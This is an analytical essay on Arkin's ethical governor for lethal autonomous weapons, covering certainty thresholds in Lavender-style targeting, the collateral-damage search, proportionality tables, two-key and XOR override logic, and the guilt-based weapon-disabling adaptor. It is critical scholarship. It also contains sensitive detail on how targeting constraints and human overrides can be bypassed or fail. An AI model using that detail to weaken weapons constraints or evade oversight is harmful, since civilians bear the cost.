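In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call that the Israeli army had used a program called Lavender to identify suspected militants in Gaza. His sources were six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, who said the program gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant, and that early in the war it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspects. Some officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each name before approving a strike, mostly to check that the target was a man.

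The army disputed this account, saying that it does not use an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said that analysts must examine each target independently to verify that it meets the legal requirements. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute because they cannot inspect the program or its records.

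If the officers' account is right, Lavender is an example of a certainty threshold in use. They said the army approved wide use of the program after checking a sample of several hundred names and finding it about 90 per cent accurate. If that rate held for all 37,000 people marked, about 3,700 were marked wrongly. Under the cost formula, a threshold of 0.9 implies that a wrongful killing is nine times as bad as a correct one is good. The reporting gives no sign that anyone made that comparison explicitly.

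The 90 per cent figure also depends on what counted as correct. The officers said the check was for links to Hamas, which ran Gaza's government and police as well as an armed wing. A clerk in a Hamas ministry may have such a link but be a civilian. One source told Abraham that the training data had included employees of the Hamas-run internal security ministry, whom he did not consider militants. Software trained on such data could be perfectly calibrated in estimating whether someone is linked to Hamas and still be badly wrong about who is a lawful target. In the governor's terms, p would be defined wrongly, and changing τ would not correct that.

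According to the officers, no fixed score made a person a target, and staff lowered the threshold on days when commanders wanted more targets. If lowering τ from 0.95 to 0.8 adds 1,000 people, all with scores between those values, and the scores are calibrated, then between 50 and 200 of those people are not militants. Staff can produce the longer list in seconds, without new evidence about anyone on it.

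In the process the officers described, a person still approved each strike, however briefly. But in April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting guidance to envisage "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets on its own. If armies field such systems, a person who only monitors may have a few seconds to notice a wrong identification, and τ will determine the outcome in most cases before that person can act.

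## Proportionality as a search over weapons and release points

A target that has passed the certainty threshold and the constraints may still have civilians near it. Before the aircraft may fire, the governor has to find an attack that keeps harm to civilians within a set limit. A component called the collateral damage estimator searches for one by calculating whom and what the blast would reach for each weapon and each point from which the aircraft could release it.

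### The search step by step

The estimator starts from the target, its surroundings and its military necessity, which here means the priority number from 1 to 5. It then works through the following steps:

1. Select the weapon most likely to destroy the target.
2. List the release positions from which that weapon would neutralise the target, and discard any that break a prohibition, for instance because the blast would damage a hospital.
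3. Estimate the "carnage" for each remaining position and keep the position with the lowest figure.
4. If that figure is acceptable for the target's priority, return the weapon and the position. The robot may then fire.
5. If the figure is too high, or step 2 left no positions, switch to a less effective weapon and search again. When no weapons remain, the governor suppresses the attack.

Arkin's group gave each weapon a set of hypothetical figures. Against a convoy of two to four vehicles, they are as follows:

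| Weapon | Chance of neutralising the convoy | Radius of harm to combatants | Radius of harm to noncombatants | Radius of structural damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain gun | 2% | 0.5 ft | 1 ft | 0.5 ft |
| Hellfire missile | 20% | 10 ft | 20 ft | 10 ft |
| GBU-12, a 500-pound guided bomb | 90% | 1,000 ft | 2,000 ft | 500 ft |

The bomb endangers civilians over nearly half a square mile, which is 10,000 times the area for the missile, less than half a tennis court. In every row of the table, the radius for noncombatants is twice the radius for combatants. The designers do not explain this, but the reason may be that soldiers often have armour or a trench and civilians seldom do.

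They also do not publish a formula for carnage, saying only that the program calculates it "in a utilitarian manner" from structural damage and from casualties among noncombatants, combatants and friendly troops. If enemy deaths raised the total, the program would favour attacks that killed fewer of its intended targets. That was probably not the intention, since Arkin and colleagues later computed collateral damage only from noncombatant casualties, friendly casualties and damage to civilian property.

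To calculate any such total, a program needs an exact figure for how many houses equal one life. In *AWS compliance with the ethical principle of proportionality*, the philosopher Zając (2023) asks whether making twenty families homeless is better than killing one person. He thinks most people would regard an exact answer, such as seven families but not eight, as a mark of insanity.

### How much harm each priority allows

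In step 4, the program looks up the target's priority in a table that grades collateral damage as none, low, medium or high. The most it allows at each priority is as follows:

| Priority of the target | Most collateral damage allowed |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Low |
| 3 | Medium |
| 4 | Medium |
| 5 | High |

The designers call these values purely hypothetical. An army using the table would have to replace them and decide how many deaths count as "low" or "high", which the published account does not specify. The rows for 3 and 4 are identical, so moving a target from one to the other does not change how much harm the program allows.

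Necessity also affects how the robot reacts after a strike. The ethical adaptor, which disables weapons as a variable for guilt rises, calculates each increase as

Guilt = a(β − θ)

where β measures the harm done, θ is a threshold set for the robot before the mission, and a is a factor between 0 and 1 that may be lower when the mission's necessity is high. Arkin and colleagues set it at 0.75 for a mission of middling necessity. On an important mission, therefore, the robot may be allowed to cause more harm and also lose its weapons more slowly when it causes more than it predicted.

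### A convoy at priority 2

Suppose a convoy has stopped on a road. A farmhouse where 12 people live is 1,500 feet to the north, and a herdsman is 1,200 feet to the south. The priority is 2, and the staff have defined "low" damage as no more than two civilian deaths. The program counts every civilian inside the noncombatant radius as a casualty.

The program tries the bomb first. A bomb that lands on the convoy would reach both the farmhouse and the herdsman, causing 13 civilian casualties. But the convoy only has to be within 1,000 feet of the impact, so the program can move the impact point. If the bomb lands 600 feet to the south, the farmhouse is 2,100 feet away and out of range, and the herdsman is the only civilian casualty. No impact point within 1,000 feet of the convoy avoids civilian casualties entirely. The program classes one death as low, so it selects the bomb.

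The search ends there, so the program never evaluates the Hellfire missile. A Hellfire aimed at the convoy would harm no civilians, since the nearest is 1,200 feet away and the missile's radius is 20 feet. The program has minimised harm only for the first acceptable weapon, not across all the weapons on board.

When the most effective weapon is also the most destructive, the published algorithm puts effectiveness first. This is easy to miss in prose descriptions. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018), which surveys such systems, describes the estimator as looking for the combination of weapon, targeting pattern and position that maximises the chance of neutralising the target while minimising collateral damage, and the designers describe it in much the same way.

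If the same convoy has only priority 1, the table forbids any collateral damage, so the program rejects the bomb and finds a position from which the missile causes none, and the herdsman survives. At a slightly higher priority, the program uses the bomb and the herdsman dies, even though the aircraft also carries the missile.

There is a reasonable case for the bomb. The missile would leave the convoy intact four times out of five, and the trucks might then deliver their shells. If V is the value of destroying the convoy, measured in civilian lives, the bomb is better when

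0.9V − 1 > 0.2V

which means that V must be more than about 1.4. Many commanders would accept that for a convoy of ammunition. But the program does not make this comparison. It would still return the bomb if the missile had an 89 per cent chance of success, and then V would have to exceed 100 to justify the herdsman's death.

The published algorithm also considers only one weapon at a time. The simulated aircraft carried four Hellfires. If each has an independent 20 per cent chance of success, firing all four gives a 59 per cent chance (1 − 0.8<sup>4</sup>) that at least one succeeds, still with no civilian casualties.

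A programmer could improve the search by having it evaluate every weapon and return the least harmful one that meets a minimum chance of success. In this example, it would choose the missile with a minimum of 20 per cent and the bomb with a minimum of 50 per cent, unless in the second case it could also consider firing several missiles. Someone would have to set that minimum and be answerable for it.

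### Whether the search satisfies double intention

The stated guide for this step is Walzer's principle of double intention, which he developed from the medieval doctrine of double effect. Under that doctrine, a soldier may do something he knows will kill civilians if the act is a legitimate act of war, he does not intend their deaths as an end or a means, and the good he achieves compensates for the harm.

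Walzer thought this excused too much, because a bomber crew can sincerely not intend to kill the people under their bombs and still do nothing to spare them. He therefore required a second intention. The soldier must also try to minimize the harm he foresees, "accepting costs to himself".

The requirement follows from Walzer's view of civilians. In *War's Means, and the Importance of Fighting Well*, a chapter of *Just and Unjust Wars*, he argues that civilians keep their rights in wartime and that an army may not use civilians even for a legitimate military purpose. He writes that soldiers who respect those rights are acting justly, not merely kindly. On this view, the attacker owes it to the herdsman to look for an attack that spares him.

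Walzer gives the example of Free French airmen in the Second World War, who had to attack targets in occupied France, among their own people. They increasingly flew at very low altitude, which put them in more danger but let them bomb more precisely.

The estimator does part of what Walzer asks by trying many release positions and choosing the least harmful, which a pilot under fire might not have time to do. Arkin and colleagues argue that the robot considers more options than a typical soldier would. In the convoy example, however, the estimator does not try an option that would kill no civilians, which is hard to reconcile with reducing harm "as far as possible".

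The designers could reply that Walzer does not require soldiers to make their mission hopeless. He limits the risk they must accept to roughly the point where any more would almost certainly doom the operation or cause losses too heavy for it to be repeated. Relying on a single missile with a 20 per cent chance of success might go beyond that limit, but using four with a combined chance of 59 per cent would not, and the aircraft would still have its bombs if they failed.

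Risks should be easier to accept for a robot than for a soldier, because the main loss would be the machine. The published algorithm, however, has no term for danger to the aircraft. It will not reject an exposed release position to protect the aircraft, but it will not favor one either, because it uses the same radii for each weapon at every altitude. The algorithm also does not account for time. If the convoy is about to drive on, waiting ten minutes might spare both the herdsman and the farmhouse, but the governor requests another plan only after refusing an attack, and here it has approved one.

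Article 57 of Additional Protocol I imposes a similar duty. It requires attackers to take all feasible precautions in choosing means and methods, to avoid or at least minimise harm to civilians. This duty is separate from the ban on excessive harm. One civilian death might not be excessive for destroying an ammunition convoy, but the attack could still be unlawful if the missile was a feasible alternative. Lawyers could disagree about whether a weapon that fails 80 per cent of the time is a feasible alternative, but not about one that is nearly as effective as the bomb.

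### A fixed table and the test of excessive harm

Zając follows the lawyer Daniele Amoroso in dividing the legal test of proportionality into three parts: estimating the harm, assessing the military advantage, which must be "concrete and direct", and deciding whether the harm is excessive. In the prototype, the estimator predicts the harm, the priority number stands in for the military advantage, and the table determines whether the harm is excessive.

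The table is hardest to defend at priority 5, its highest, where the program accepts "high" damage, a category with no upper limit. Sharkey (2012), in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, imagines a strike near a school with 200 children, in which software picks a munition that kills 50 of them instead of all 200. The governor would permit that strike if the target had priority 5 and no prohibition covered the school.

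Zając points out that "excessive" does not mean "extensive", so a very important target can lawfully justify a great deal of harm. But the law requires comparing the harm with the military advantage each time. Fifty deaths might not be excessive for an enemy headquarters, while 5,000 almost certainly would be, and the table treats the two alike. At priority 1 the table is too strict, because it forbids any civilian harm when the law would sometimes allow a little.

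The table also ignores the chance of success. An attack that will probably fail offers less military advantage, so it should justify less harm. If the program rejects the bomb, the chance of success falls from 90 per cent to 20 per cent with the missile and 2 per cent with the chain gun, but the permitted harm stays the same. The problem is easy to miss because these weapons usually do far less damage than the bomb, but a missile fired at a truck in a crowded street could kill several people for a one-in-five chance of stopping the convoy. Multiplying the target's value by the weapon's chance of success before consulting the table would correct this, but the priorities are ranks, so someone would first have to convert them into quantities.

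The estimator counts only what lies inside its circles. Zając gives the example of a strike on a bridge that also damages the power station next to it. People later die because their phones have run down and they cannot call an ambulance. He believes an attacker must count such deaths. He proposes that military staff load the locations of essential infrastructure into the weapon's memory, with restrictions on attacking anything nearby. The governor could store those restrictions as prohibitions, so it would not have to predict the effects of a power cut.

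The lawyer Gary Solis, whom Zając quotes, says that "no matrix, no order, no formula" resolves the dilemma of proportionality. J. D. Wright nevertheless proposed a matrix that rates both harm and advantage as marginal, moderate or substantial. Zając considers it an improvement on the bare legal rule, but "marginal" and "moderate" are still vague, as "excessive" is in the rule. He says that Arkin's table, with its five priorities and four grades of damage, has the same problem. A staff officer who has to rate four deaths as "low" or "medium" still has to judge whether they are too many.

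Even a case with known numbers can be difficult. Solis describes an American captain under fire, with two wounded men, who fired missiles at a building that he knew held a mother and child. The philosopher Thomas Hurka thinks a nation must give its soldiers' lives and enemy civilians' lives roughly equal weight, which would make this case borderline. Zając adds that commanders can rarely estimate how many lives an attack will save, so a program could seldom apply even Hurka's ratio.

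### Whether a program can make the judgment

Sharkey, a professor of artificial intelligence and robotics at the University of Sheffield, published *Weapons of Indiscriminate Lethality* in 2009, the same year as the prototype. In it he named the two most serious ethical concerns as robots' inability to tell combatants from noncombatants and their inability to ensure a proportionate response. In a 2012 article, he separated an easy proportionality problem from a hard one. The easy problem is choosing and aiming a weapon to minimize collateral damage, for which the US military already used software called bugsplat. The hard problem is deciding whether to use force at all, which may depend on whether a strike would turn the local population against the attacker. He considers that a qualitative, subjective decision for an accountable human commander.

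Sharkey's distinction fits the estimator closely. The loop over release positions addresses the easy problem, and the table stores a person's earlier answer to the hard one. He goes too far in saying that Arkin's system has no inference engine, because the prototype had a logic interpreter. But he is right that the system cannot interpret the law in a new context and that it depends on perception systems that others had yet to build.

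In *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, a survey of attempts to build ethics into machines, Nallur (2020) wrote that no known ethical governor could perform the inference needed to assess whether a response is proportional. He argued that proportionality is fundamentally difficult to assess, and therefore to turn into constraints. The prototype does produce a yes or no at this step, so he must mean that its answer is not really a judgment of proportionality. Zając, who is much friendlier to autonomous weapons, agrees that software without a human level of understanding cannot decide what is excessive.

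Both wrote before today's language models, which can produce a plausible legal opinion about a strike. Testers would need a collection of cases with agreed answers to judge whether such opinions are any good. Zając doubted that military lawyers and ethicists could supply a collection good enough for training a program, and the same shortage makes it hard to test one.

The usual reply is that the program does not have to make the judgment. Armed forces already rely on numerical estimates of collateral damage, and a person decides what to do with them. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, for example, American commanders needed the defense secretary's approval for strikes they expected to kill more than 30 civilians. The estimate determined who had to decide on a strike, not whether the strike was lawful. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance*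 (2025) similarly argues that when software advises commanders, someone has to weigh the threats it detects against the risks of the proposed response in the current situation, and that this will usually involve human control.

If an aircraft loses its radio link, its governor has no connection to a human operator, so a person would have to judge proportionality in advance. An article on Völkerrechtsblog, a blog about international law, argues that a commander can lawfully do this before sending out an autonomous weapon. Zając describes three ways to do it. Commanders could use such weapons only where there are no civilians, set a limit on collateral damage for one specific target, or attach a "price tag" to a class of targets. With a price tag, they would decide every few days how many civilian lives a generic tank in a given sector was worth, and the weapon would only estimate the harm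 and compare it with that number.

Amoroso rejects assigning numerical values to targets because it turns proportionality into a merely quantitative exercise. Another lawyer, Marcus Wagner, objects that nobody can know in advance what destroying a radar installation will be worth at a particular moment. Zając replies that an estimate made an hour or a day earlier is often good enough. A railway line that matters today will probably matter tomorrow, although a building at the centre of the enemy's defences may lose its importance within an hour. He answers the complaint that no factory is worth "x civilians" by arguing that people can agree on bounds without agreeing on an exact figure. Almost everyone would call 100 civilian deaths excessive for destroying a tank, but few would call one death excessive in most circumstances.

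These replies are persuasive for tanks in open country, where a cautious commander can set the limit near one and lose little. They are less persuasive in a city, where most attacks fall between the agreed bounds and who is killed depends on the limit. Zając notes that a pilot, unlike software, might deliberately underestimate the damage so that a strike can go ahead. But he also reports that commanders tend to overrate the advantage of the attacks they favour, and under his scheme commanders would set the limit.

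The prototype's table is a price list of this kind, with words in place of numbers and no expiry date.

Armies may already use something similar with people in charge. The intelligence officers who described Lavender to Yuval Abraham said that early in the war in Gaza, the Israeli army allowed strikes to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant, and sometimes more than 100 for a senior commander. The army disputed his account and said it assesses proportionality individually for each strike. If the officers are right, the target's rank set the allowance, and the person approving a strike did not have to consider whether killing that particular man justified killing 15 bystanders.

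## Who can change or override the constraints

People can change the governor's constraints, just as whoever sets a limit of 15 civilian deaths for a strike can change it the next day. Staff can edit the constraints before a mission, and an operator can reverse the governor's decision during it. After a strike, the ethical adaptor can disable some of the robot's weapons. The designers made some of these changes much harder than others.

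### Changing the rules before a mission

Changing the laws of war encoded in long-term memory takes two-key permission. Two authorised people must each approve the change, so no officer can delete the prohibition on attacking hospitals alone. Nuclear missile crews work on the same principle, with two officers turning separate keys to launch.

The designers describe no such rule for short-term memory, which holds the orders for a single mission, including every obligation to fire. A commander who wants the robot to fire more often can therefore load a broader obligation without changing the treaties. The commander might also be able to switch off a prohibition's active flag. The designers do not specify whether doing that to an encoded law counts as a change that needs two keys. It should, because the governor ignores an inactive prohibition just as it would a deleted one.

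People can also make mistakes when writing the rules. In *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and Duncan assign responsibility both to whoever writes the rules of engagement and to whoever translates them into a form the machine can use. They point out that badly worded or badly explained rules, read only by humans, have already contributed to unnecessary deaths among soldiers and to violations of the law.

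### What the operator accepts

The responsibility advisor is a program that makes a named person accept a mission and its rules before the robot leaves. The group built part of it into MissionLab, where an operator must complete five steps:

1. He enters his name, his military ID number and the date of his latest training. A server standing in for the Global Information Grid checks them. The design admits only military personnel, because civilians have no legal authority to conduct lethal operations.
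2. He chooses a mission from a library of missions that a superior has already approved. He can compare them, read their histories or rehearse one in simulation.
3. He reads a plain-text description of each obligation, one at a time, and clicks a box to confirm that he is familiar with it. The program then shows him related cases from the news, with the laws that apply and a rating of how relevant each case is.
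4. He does the same for prohibitions, but only those that someone has added or changed since his training.
5. He types his name to accept final responsibility, and the advisor passes the constraints to the governor.

The advisor collects the operator's identity, training date, choice of mission and acceptance of each rule it showed him. An investigator could use this to establish who sent the robot out and what that person had been told. The designers do not describe how the prototype stores this information.

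In the full design, the explanations must also show how the commander established military necessity, how the robot identifies combatants and how it will calculate a proportionate response. The operator must also read expert ethicists' opinions on similar past missions.

To test the prototype, an experimenter logged on as a new user for two missions. One was based on a real case in which American forces declined to bomb Taliban fighters at a funeral. The advisor displayed the user's obligation to fire on such targets and the prohibition on doing so near cultural property. The other came from a video called "Apache Rules the Night", in which a helicopter fires on three men planting a bomb. Two die, and the pilot is then told to kill the third, who is wounded. Here the advisor displayed the user's duties towards prisoners. The right text appeared on the screen in both missions, but the group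 was still studying whether such advice makes operators obey the law more often.

An operator on his thirtieth mission may accept the obligations without reading them, as people routinely do with software licences. He also accepts a description of each rule, not its logical form, and it would be unfair to blame him for any difference between the two.

### Overriding the governor in both directions

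During a mission, the governor's decision sets a variable called permission-to-fire. If G is the governor's setting and O is true when the operator overrides it, the final value is

Permission = G XOR O

XOR, or "exclusive or", is true when exactly one of the two terms is true. An override therefore always reverses the governor's decision.

| Governor's decision | Operator overrides? | Result |
|---|---|---|
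| Hold fire | No | The robot cannot fire |
| Hold fire | Yes | The robot can fire |
| Permit fire | No | The robot can fire |
| Permit fire | Yes | The robot cannot fire |

A single operator can stop a shot immediately from his console without reading any explanation. Arkin compared this control to "a big red button" when he spoke to Communications of the ACM. It is useful only if the radio link works and the operator notices the problem in time.

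Making the robot fire after a refusal is much slower. The program shows the operator each prohibition the shot would violate and explains it, and he must check off each one. He can also ask to see the law itself. Two people, ideally the operator and his immediate superior, must then send separate coded messages in the correct order, and neither message may come from the robot. The group adapted this requirement from an American safety rule for unmanned weapons. After accepting an override, the system reports it to military lawyers and international authorities. An army would probably resist the reports to international authorities, since few commanders want their own possible war crimes reported abroad within seconds.

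This difference in difficulty makes sense, because a mistaken shot can kill people, whereas a mistaken stop usually means losing a target. But in many discussions of autonomous weapons, "override" means only stopping an attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) adapt a scale of human control from Sharkey. At one level, a program selects and engages targets under a supervisor who can override its choices and abort the attack. Arkin's operator can also launch an attack that the program has refused.

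The XOR formula carries a risk of its own, because the same signal means "stop" when the governor permits a shot and "fire" when it does not. Suppose an operator overrides an attack on a convoy on an open road. G and O are both true, so the robot holds its fire. A minute later the convoy stops beside a hospital, and the governor changes G to false. If O is still true, the formula now permits the shot. The group may have intended each override to lapse after one decision, or the software to demand two keys whenever O turns a refusal into a shot, but the published description specifies neither. Separate signals would be safer:

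Permission = (G OR P) AND NOT N

P is true when a firing override is made with both keys, and N is true when the stop button is pressed. Whenever N is true, the robot cannot fire, even if the governor permits it.

The warnings cover violated prohibitions and, where relevant, the lack of an obligation to fire. The designers mention no warning for a shot that the governor blocked because the target identification was too uncertain or the expected civilian deaths were too high. An operator would need to know those reasons at least as much.

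Requiring two keys protects against one rash or malicious person, but much less against two people who agree. *Ethical Restraint of Lethal Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Arkin, 2014) includes a transcript of the Apache video and identifies the speakers as probably the pilot and a commander. The pilot reports that the man is wounded, and the commander tells the pilot without hesitation to hit the man. The system would accept keys from such a pair. The need for a second key would not have stopped them, though the warnings or the prospect of a report to lawyers might have made them reconsider.

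### Who answers for the shot

When people override a refusal, the designers consider the robot an extension of the soldier and no longer autonomous. The people who issued the override accept all responsibility for what it does.

If the robot fires without an override, Arkin and colleagues hold the people who designed, deployed and commanded it responsible. They argue from the Nuremberg trials, where following orders excused a soldier only if he also believed that the act was permissible and the only morally reasonable one available. People supply a robot's "beliefs" as data, which investigators can inspect, so the group traces the blame back to those people.

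Robert Sparrow had argued that this kind of tracing fails. In his view, someone must be responsible for any war crime, and blaming the commander for what an autonomous machine did would be unjust to both the commander and the victims. The group answers that the responsibility advisor solves the problem by making the assignment explicit. This would help a court find the person who accepted the mission. But accepting responsibility does not give anyone control over a robot that mistakes a bus for a troop carrier. Societies hold people liable for some things they cannot control, as when a company pays for damage its products cause, but convicting an operator of a war crime on that basis is much harder to justify.

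Matthias argued that operators can no longer predict what a machine will do once it learns, so it may be unjust to hold the operators responsible. The group responded by keeping opaque forms of learning out of the ethical components. The stored constraints may change only between missions, and the advisor must explain each change to the operator. This addresses the problem for the constraints, but today's perception software usually consists of neural networks trained on examples, and the networks' mistakes are hard for an operator to foresee.

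The public seems to share some of the group's assumptions about blame. In Arkin's survey, respondents held the soldier most responsible for lethal errors by a robot under his control. They blamed the robot's designer 31 per cent less for these errors than for errors by an autonomous robot. The group's scheme assigns responsibility only to people, but 40 per cent of respondents held an autonomous robot itself responsible to a significant or very significant extent.

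### Whether an overridable prohibition is inviolable

Arkin and colleagues call the prohibitions "inviolable constraints", which is hard to reconcile with a procedure for violating them. They answer that the robot may never override the prohibitions on its own, but a human may decide to.

The group wants the robot to obey the laws of war whatever the consequences. Only a human commander or statesman may decide that a catastrophe justifies breaking them, and he must bear the guilt for it. This position comes from Walzer, who describes several attitudes to the laws. Some people ignore them whenever a utilitarian argument favours it, some let them erode because their cause seems urgent, some obey them whatever the consequences, and some break them only to prevent an imminent catastrophe. On Walzer's view, the victims' rights remain in force even while a commander or statesman overrides them.

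The constraints are "inviolable" within the governor's own reasoning, because no number of obligations can outweigh a prohibition. But the override is far broader than Walzer's exception. His main example is Britain in the early years of the Second World War, when he thought the danger of a Nazi victory might have justified bombing German cities. A drone operator looking at a few trucks almost never faces a comparable danger. The override doesn't require a threat of catastrophe, so two officers can use it just because they want to destroy the trucks.

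There are also ordinary reasons to override a refusal, which Walzer's argument does not cover. The map may label a barn as a church, or the enemy may be firing from a museum that has lost its legal protection, an exception the published formula lacks. Overriding the governor in these cases corrects the program without breaking the law. Attacking a lone enemy truck that the orders don't mention would not be unlawful either. Because the governor already distinguishes obligations from prohibitions, the designers could have made missing obligations easier to override and kept the strictest override for prohibitions.

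The prototypes let the operator remove prohibitions individually. If the governor then re-evaluates the shot, removing the church prohibition would leave the hospital prohibition in force. Overriding the governor's final decision on permission would bypass every remaining test.

Arkin and colleagues generally advise against using the firing override and suggest that it may be wise to leave it out, so that the system can err only by not firing. In 2014, Arkin still recommended overrides both to permit firing and to stop it, though he listed "overrides in wrong hands" among the objections to autonomous weapons. Leaving out the firing override seems better in most cases, because a commander who is sure that a refused target is lawful can often attack it with another weapon. Including the override on every robot would let anyone who steals the codes bypass the legal constraints.

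### Disabling weapons after a strike

The ethical adaptor disables weapons as its guilt value rises after strikes that do more harm than the robot predicted. If d is the actual harm of a given kind, d̂ the predicted harm and t a margin set in advance, the adaptor raises the guilt value when

d − d̂ > t

With t set to zero for civilian deaths, a single unexpected death is enough to raise the "guilt" value. Criticism from operators or friendly troops can also raise it. "Guilt" is only the name of a number, and the designers do not claim that the robot feels anything.

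Arkin and colleagues demonstrated the adaptor on a simulated unmanned helicopter that patrolled between two kill zones. The helicopter carried guided bombs, Hellfire missiles and a chain gun. The designers set the maximum guilt at 100 and the mission's military necessity at a medium level, which multiplied every increase in guilt by 0.75.

In the first kill zone, the helicopter bombed an enemy unit after predicting no civilian deaths and no excessive damage to buildings. Ground forces then found two dead noncombatants, and the robot detected that the blast had badly damaged a civilian building. The adaptor calculated the increase as follows:

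| Type of harm | Weight | Amount | Guilt added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly casualties | ∞ | 0 | 0 |
| Noncombatant casualties | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Noncombatant casualties beyond what the target's priority allowed | 50 | 1 | 37.5 |
| Structural damage beyond what the target's priority allowed | 25 | 1 | 18.75 |
| Total | | | 57.75 |

Each 1 in the two "beyond" rows represents an underestimate of one grade, from no damage to low damage. The total exceeded the threshold for the bombs, so the adaptor disabled them for the rest of the mission.

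In the second kill zone, the helicopter had to use its Hellfires. The strike again killed more noncombatants than predicted, and the guilt value reached 100. The adaptor disabled every weapon until an operator overrode it or people reviewed the mission after the helicopter's return. The published account gives no figures for this strike. If the weights were the same, the underestimate was one grade and no buildings were damaged, at least seven noncombatants must have died for guilt to reach 100. Either the second strike was much deadlier than the first, or something else added to the total.

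The designers chose the weights arbitrarily and warn against using them in real missions. Even so, the calculation shows that the adaptor mainly measures bad predictions. The two deaths added 1.5 points, and the failure to predict them added 37.5. If ten people had died and the program had still graded the damage as low, the total would have been only six points higher. If the robot had correctly predicted ten deaths, and no other harm had exceeded its estimate, the adaptor would have added no guilt, but one friendly casualty would have disabled every weapon immediately.

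Measuring bad predictions is still useful, because a robot that misjudges what its bombs will do should not keep dropping them. But when military necessity is high, the multiplier falls to 0.5, so the first strike would have added 38.5 points. The robot could have repeated the strike once without reaching the maximum.

The robot's guilt level never falls during a mission unless an operator overrides the adaptor. To restore the weapons after a complete shutdown, the operators would have to accept responsibility explicitly and submit to an outside review. The designers also planned for reviewers to add prohibitions based on the causes of unexpected harm, but they had not implemented this, so the prototype could disable a robot's bombs without correcting whatever had made its prediction wrong.

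The adaptor acts only after a strike, and it protects people later in the mission only if the robot receives an accurate count of the dead. If the perception software misclassified civilians on a bus as soldiers before the attack, it will probably count them as dead soldiers afterwards. The assessment then matches the prediction, so guilt stays at zero. Ground forces supplied the correct count in the simulation, but a robot operating alone over enemy territory may have no such source. Human investigations can also take too long. The US military took 19 days to acknowledge that the Kabul strike of August 2021 was a mistake, and an armed robot could fly many missions in that time.

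## What the 2009 simulations ran and what they left out

Arkin's group tested the governor in MissionLab to find out whether the design was feasible. The group mentions a series of test scenarios, but its account of the prototype describes only two. In one, the governor stopped an attack on enemy soldiers at a funeral. In the other, it allowed a simulated drone to bomb a convoy near a hospital.

### The simulated mission

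The drone was a fixed-wing aircraft on a "hunter-killer" mission, searching for targets and attacking the ones it found. It followed a set route over an area with two kill zones. The first zone contained a cemetery, and the second contained a hospital and an apartment building. The aircraft carried four Hellfire missiles and two GBU-12 bombs. It had authority to attack gatherings of enemy soldiers, small convoys and tanks, but only inside the kill zones.

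The designers had the controller propose an attack on every enemy target it identified, so that the governor would have something to block. The simulations therefore don't show how often a governor would have to block a more careful controller.

The scenarios also supplied the governor with correct facts, so it did not have to determine whether the people below were soldiers or whether a building was a hospital. Arkin and colleagues later conceded that making such identifications accurately was still beyond the state of the art in most situations.

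### The soldiers at the funeral

In the first run, the aircraft found a group of enemy soldiers attending a funeral in the cemetery, and the controller proposed to attack them. The governor's evidence generator recorded that the target was a muster inside the kill zone and close to a cultural landmark, and that the aircraft had identified it.

The constraint interpreter then checked the prohibitions. The soldiers were inside the mission boundaries, so the ban on attacks outside them did not apply. The cultural-property prohibition applied because the designers counted the cemetery as a cultural landmark. The interpreter sent a suppression message, and the lethality permitter blocked the attack. The planner received the name of the constraint so that it could inform the human commander, and the scenario ended.

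Because one true prohibition is enough to stop a shot, the governor never reached the obligations or the estimate of civilian harm. It might not have let the aircraft attack the same soldiers even in an open field. The mission description authorises attacks on musters, but the governor also requires an obligation, and the only one the group quotes concerns convoys. If the orders contained no obligation for musters, the governor would have blocked the attack wherever the soldiers were.

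If a second run had put the soldiers in an empty field and the aircraft had attacked them, that would have shown that the cemetery rule made the difference. The group reports no such run, though the message to the planner does show that the cemetery rule was the one that blocked the shot.

### The real funeral in Afghanistan

Arkin and colleagues loosely based this scenario on a real event. In July 2006, an American Predator drone photographed a large group of Taliban fighters in southern Afghanistan. According to CBS News' *U.S. To Probe Leaked Photo Of Taliban*, the US military later acknowledged that it had considered bombing them. It decided not to after concluding that they were in a cemetery, probably burying insurgents who had died in a coalition operation nearby earlier that day.

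NBC News' *U.S. passes up chance to strike Taliban* put the number at about 190 and reported that the group included "high-level" fighters. Intelligence officers told the network they had been prepared to fire but could not. The decision not to fire angered some in the military, but commanders said they had no regrets.

The rule came from a different source in the real case than in the simulation. CBS News reported that NBC had attributed the decision to rules of engagement that forbid attacks on cemeteries. The military gave no reason in its statement. In the prototype, the rule that protects the cemetery has "Laws of war" in its origin field. But an ordinary cemetery is not clearly cultural property under the treaties, and attending a funeral does not give enemy fighters legal protection. If NBC was right, a commander had set a stricter rule than the law requires.

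The governor's design requires two people to approve any change to an encoded law of war, but the next commander can drop a rule of engagement written for a single mission. Defense Department officials told reporters that they could not promise always to avoid cultural sites, because militants often take cover in them. The prototype's formula for cultural property has no exception for sites that militants are hiding in.

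The simulation also left out the time it took to recognise the cemetery. The American statement refers to watching the group "over a significant period of time" before establishing where the group was. The simulated governor had the cemetery's location from the start. An aircraft that had to identify the graves itself might have proposed an attack and received permission before detecting them.

The military's refusal also applied only "at that specific location and time", which left open an attack after the mourners had gone. The governor's design leaves that open too, because it evaluates each proposal separately and an attack on the road home would no longer trigger the cemetery rule. But the prototype aircraft returned to its route after a refusal, so it did not try to follow the group in this run.

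### Scenarios worked out on paper

Arkin had already used the funeral in his 2007 technical report, before the prototype existed. It was one of four scenarios in which he argued on paper for what a robot with his architecture should do. The others were the Apache helicopter attack on men planting a bomb, a sentry robot in the Korean demilitarised zone, and a robot facing a sniper in a city.

By March 2008, according to a notice from Georgia Tech (2008), Arkin was using simulations to test ethical control systems in battlefield scenarios, some of which he had modelled on real events. Of the four scenarios from 2007, only the funeral appears in the reported runs of the governor. The Apache case appears again in the test of the responsibility advisor, but that program only displayed advice to a user.

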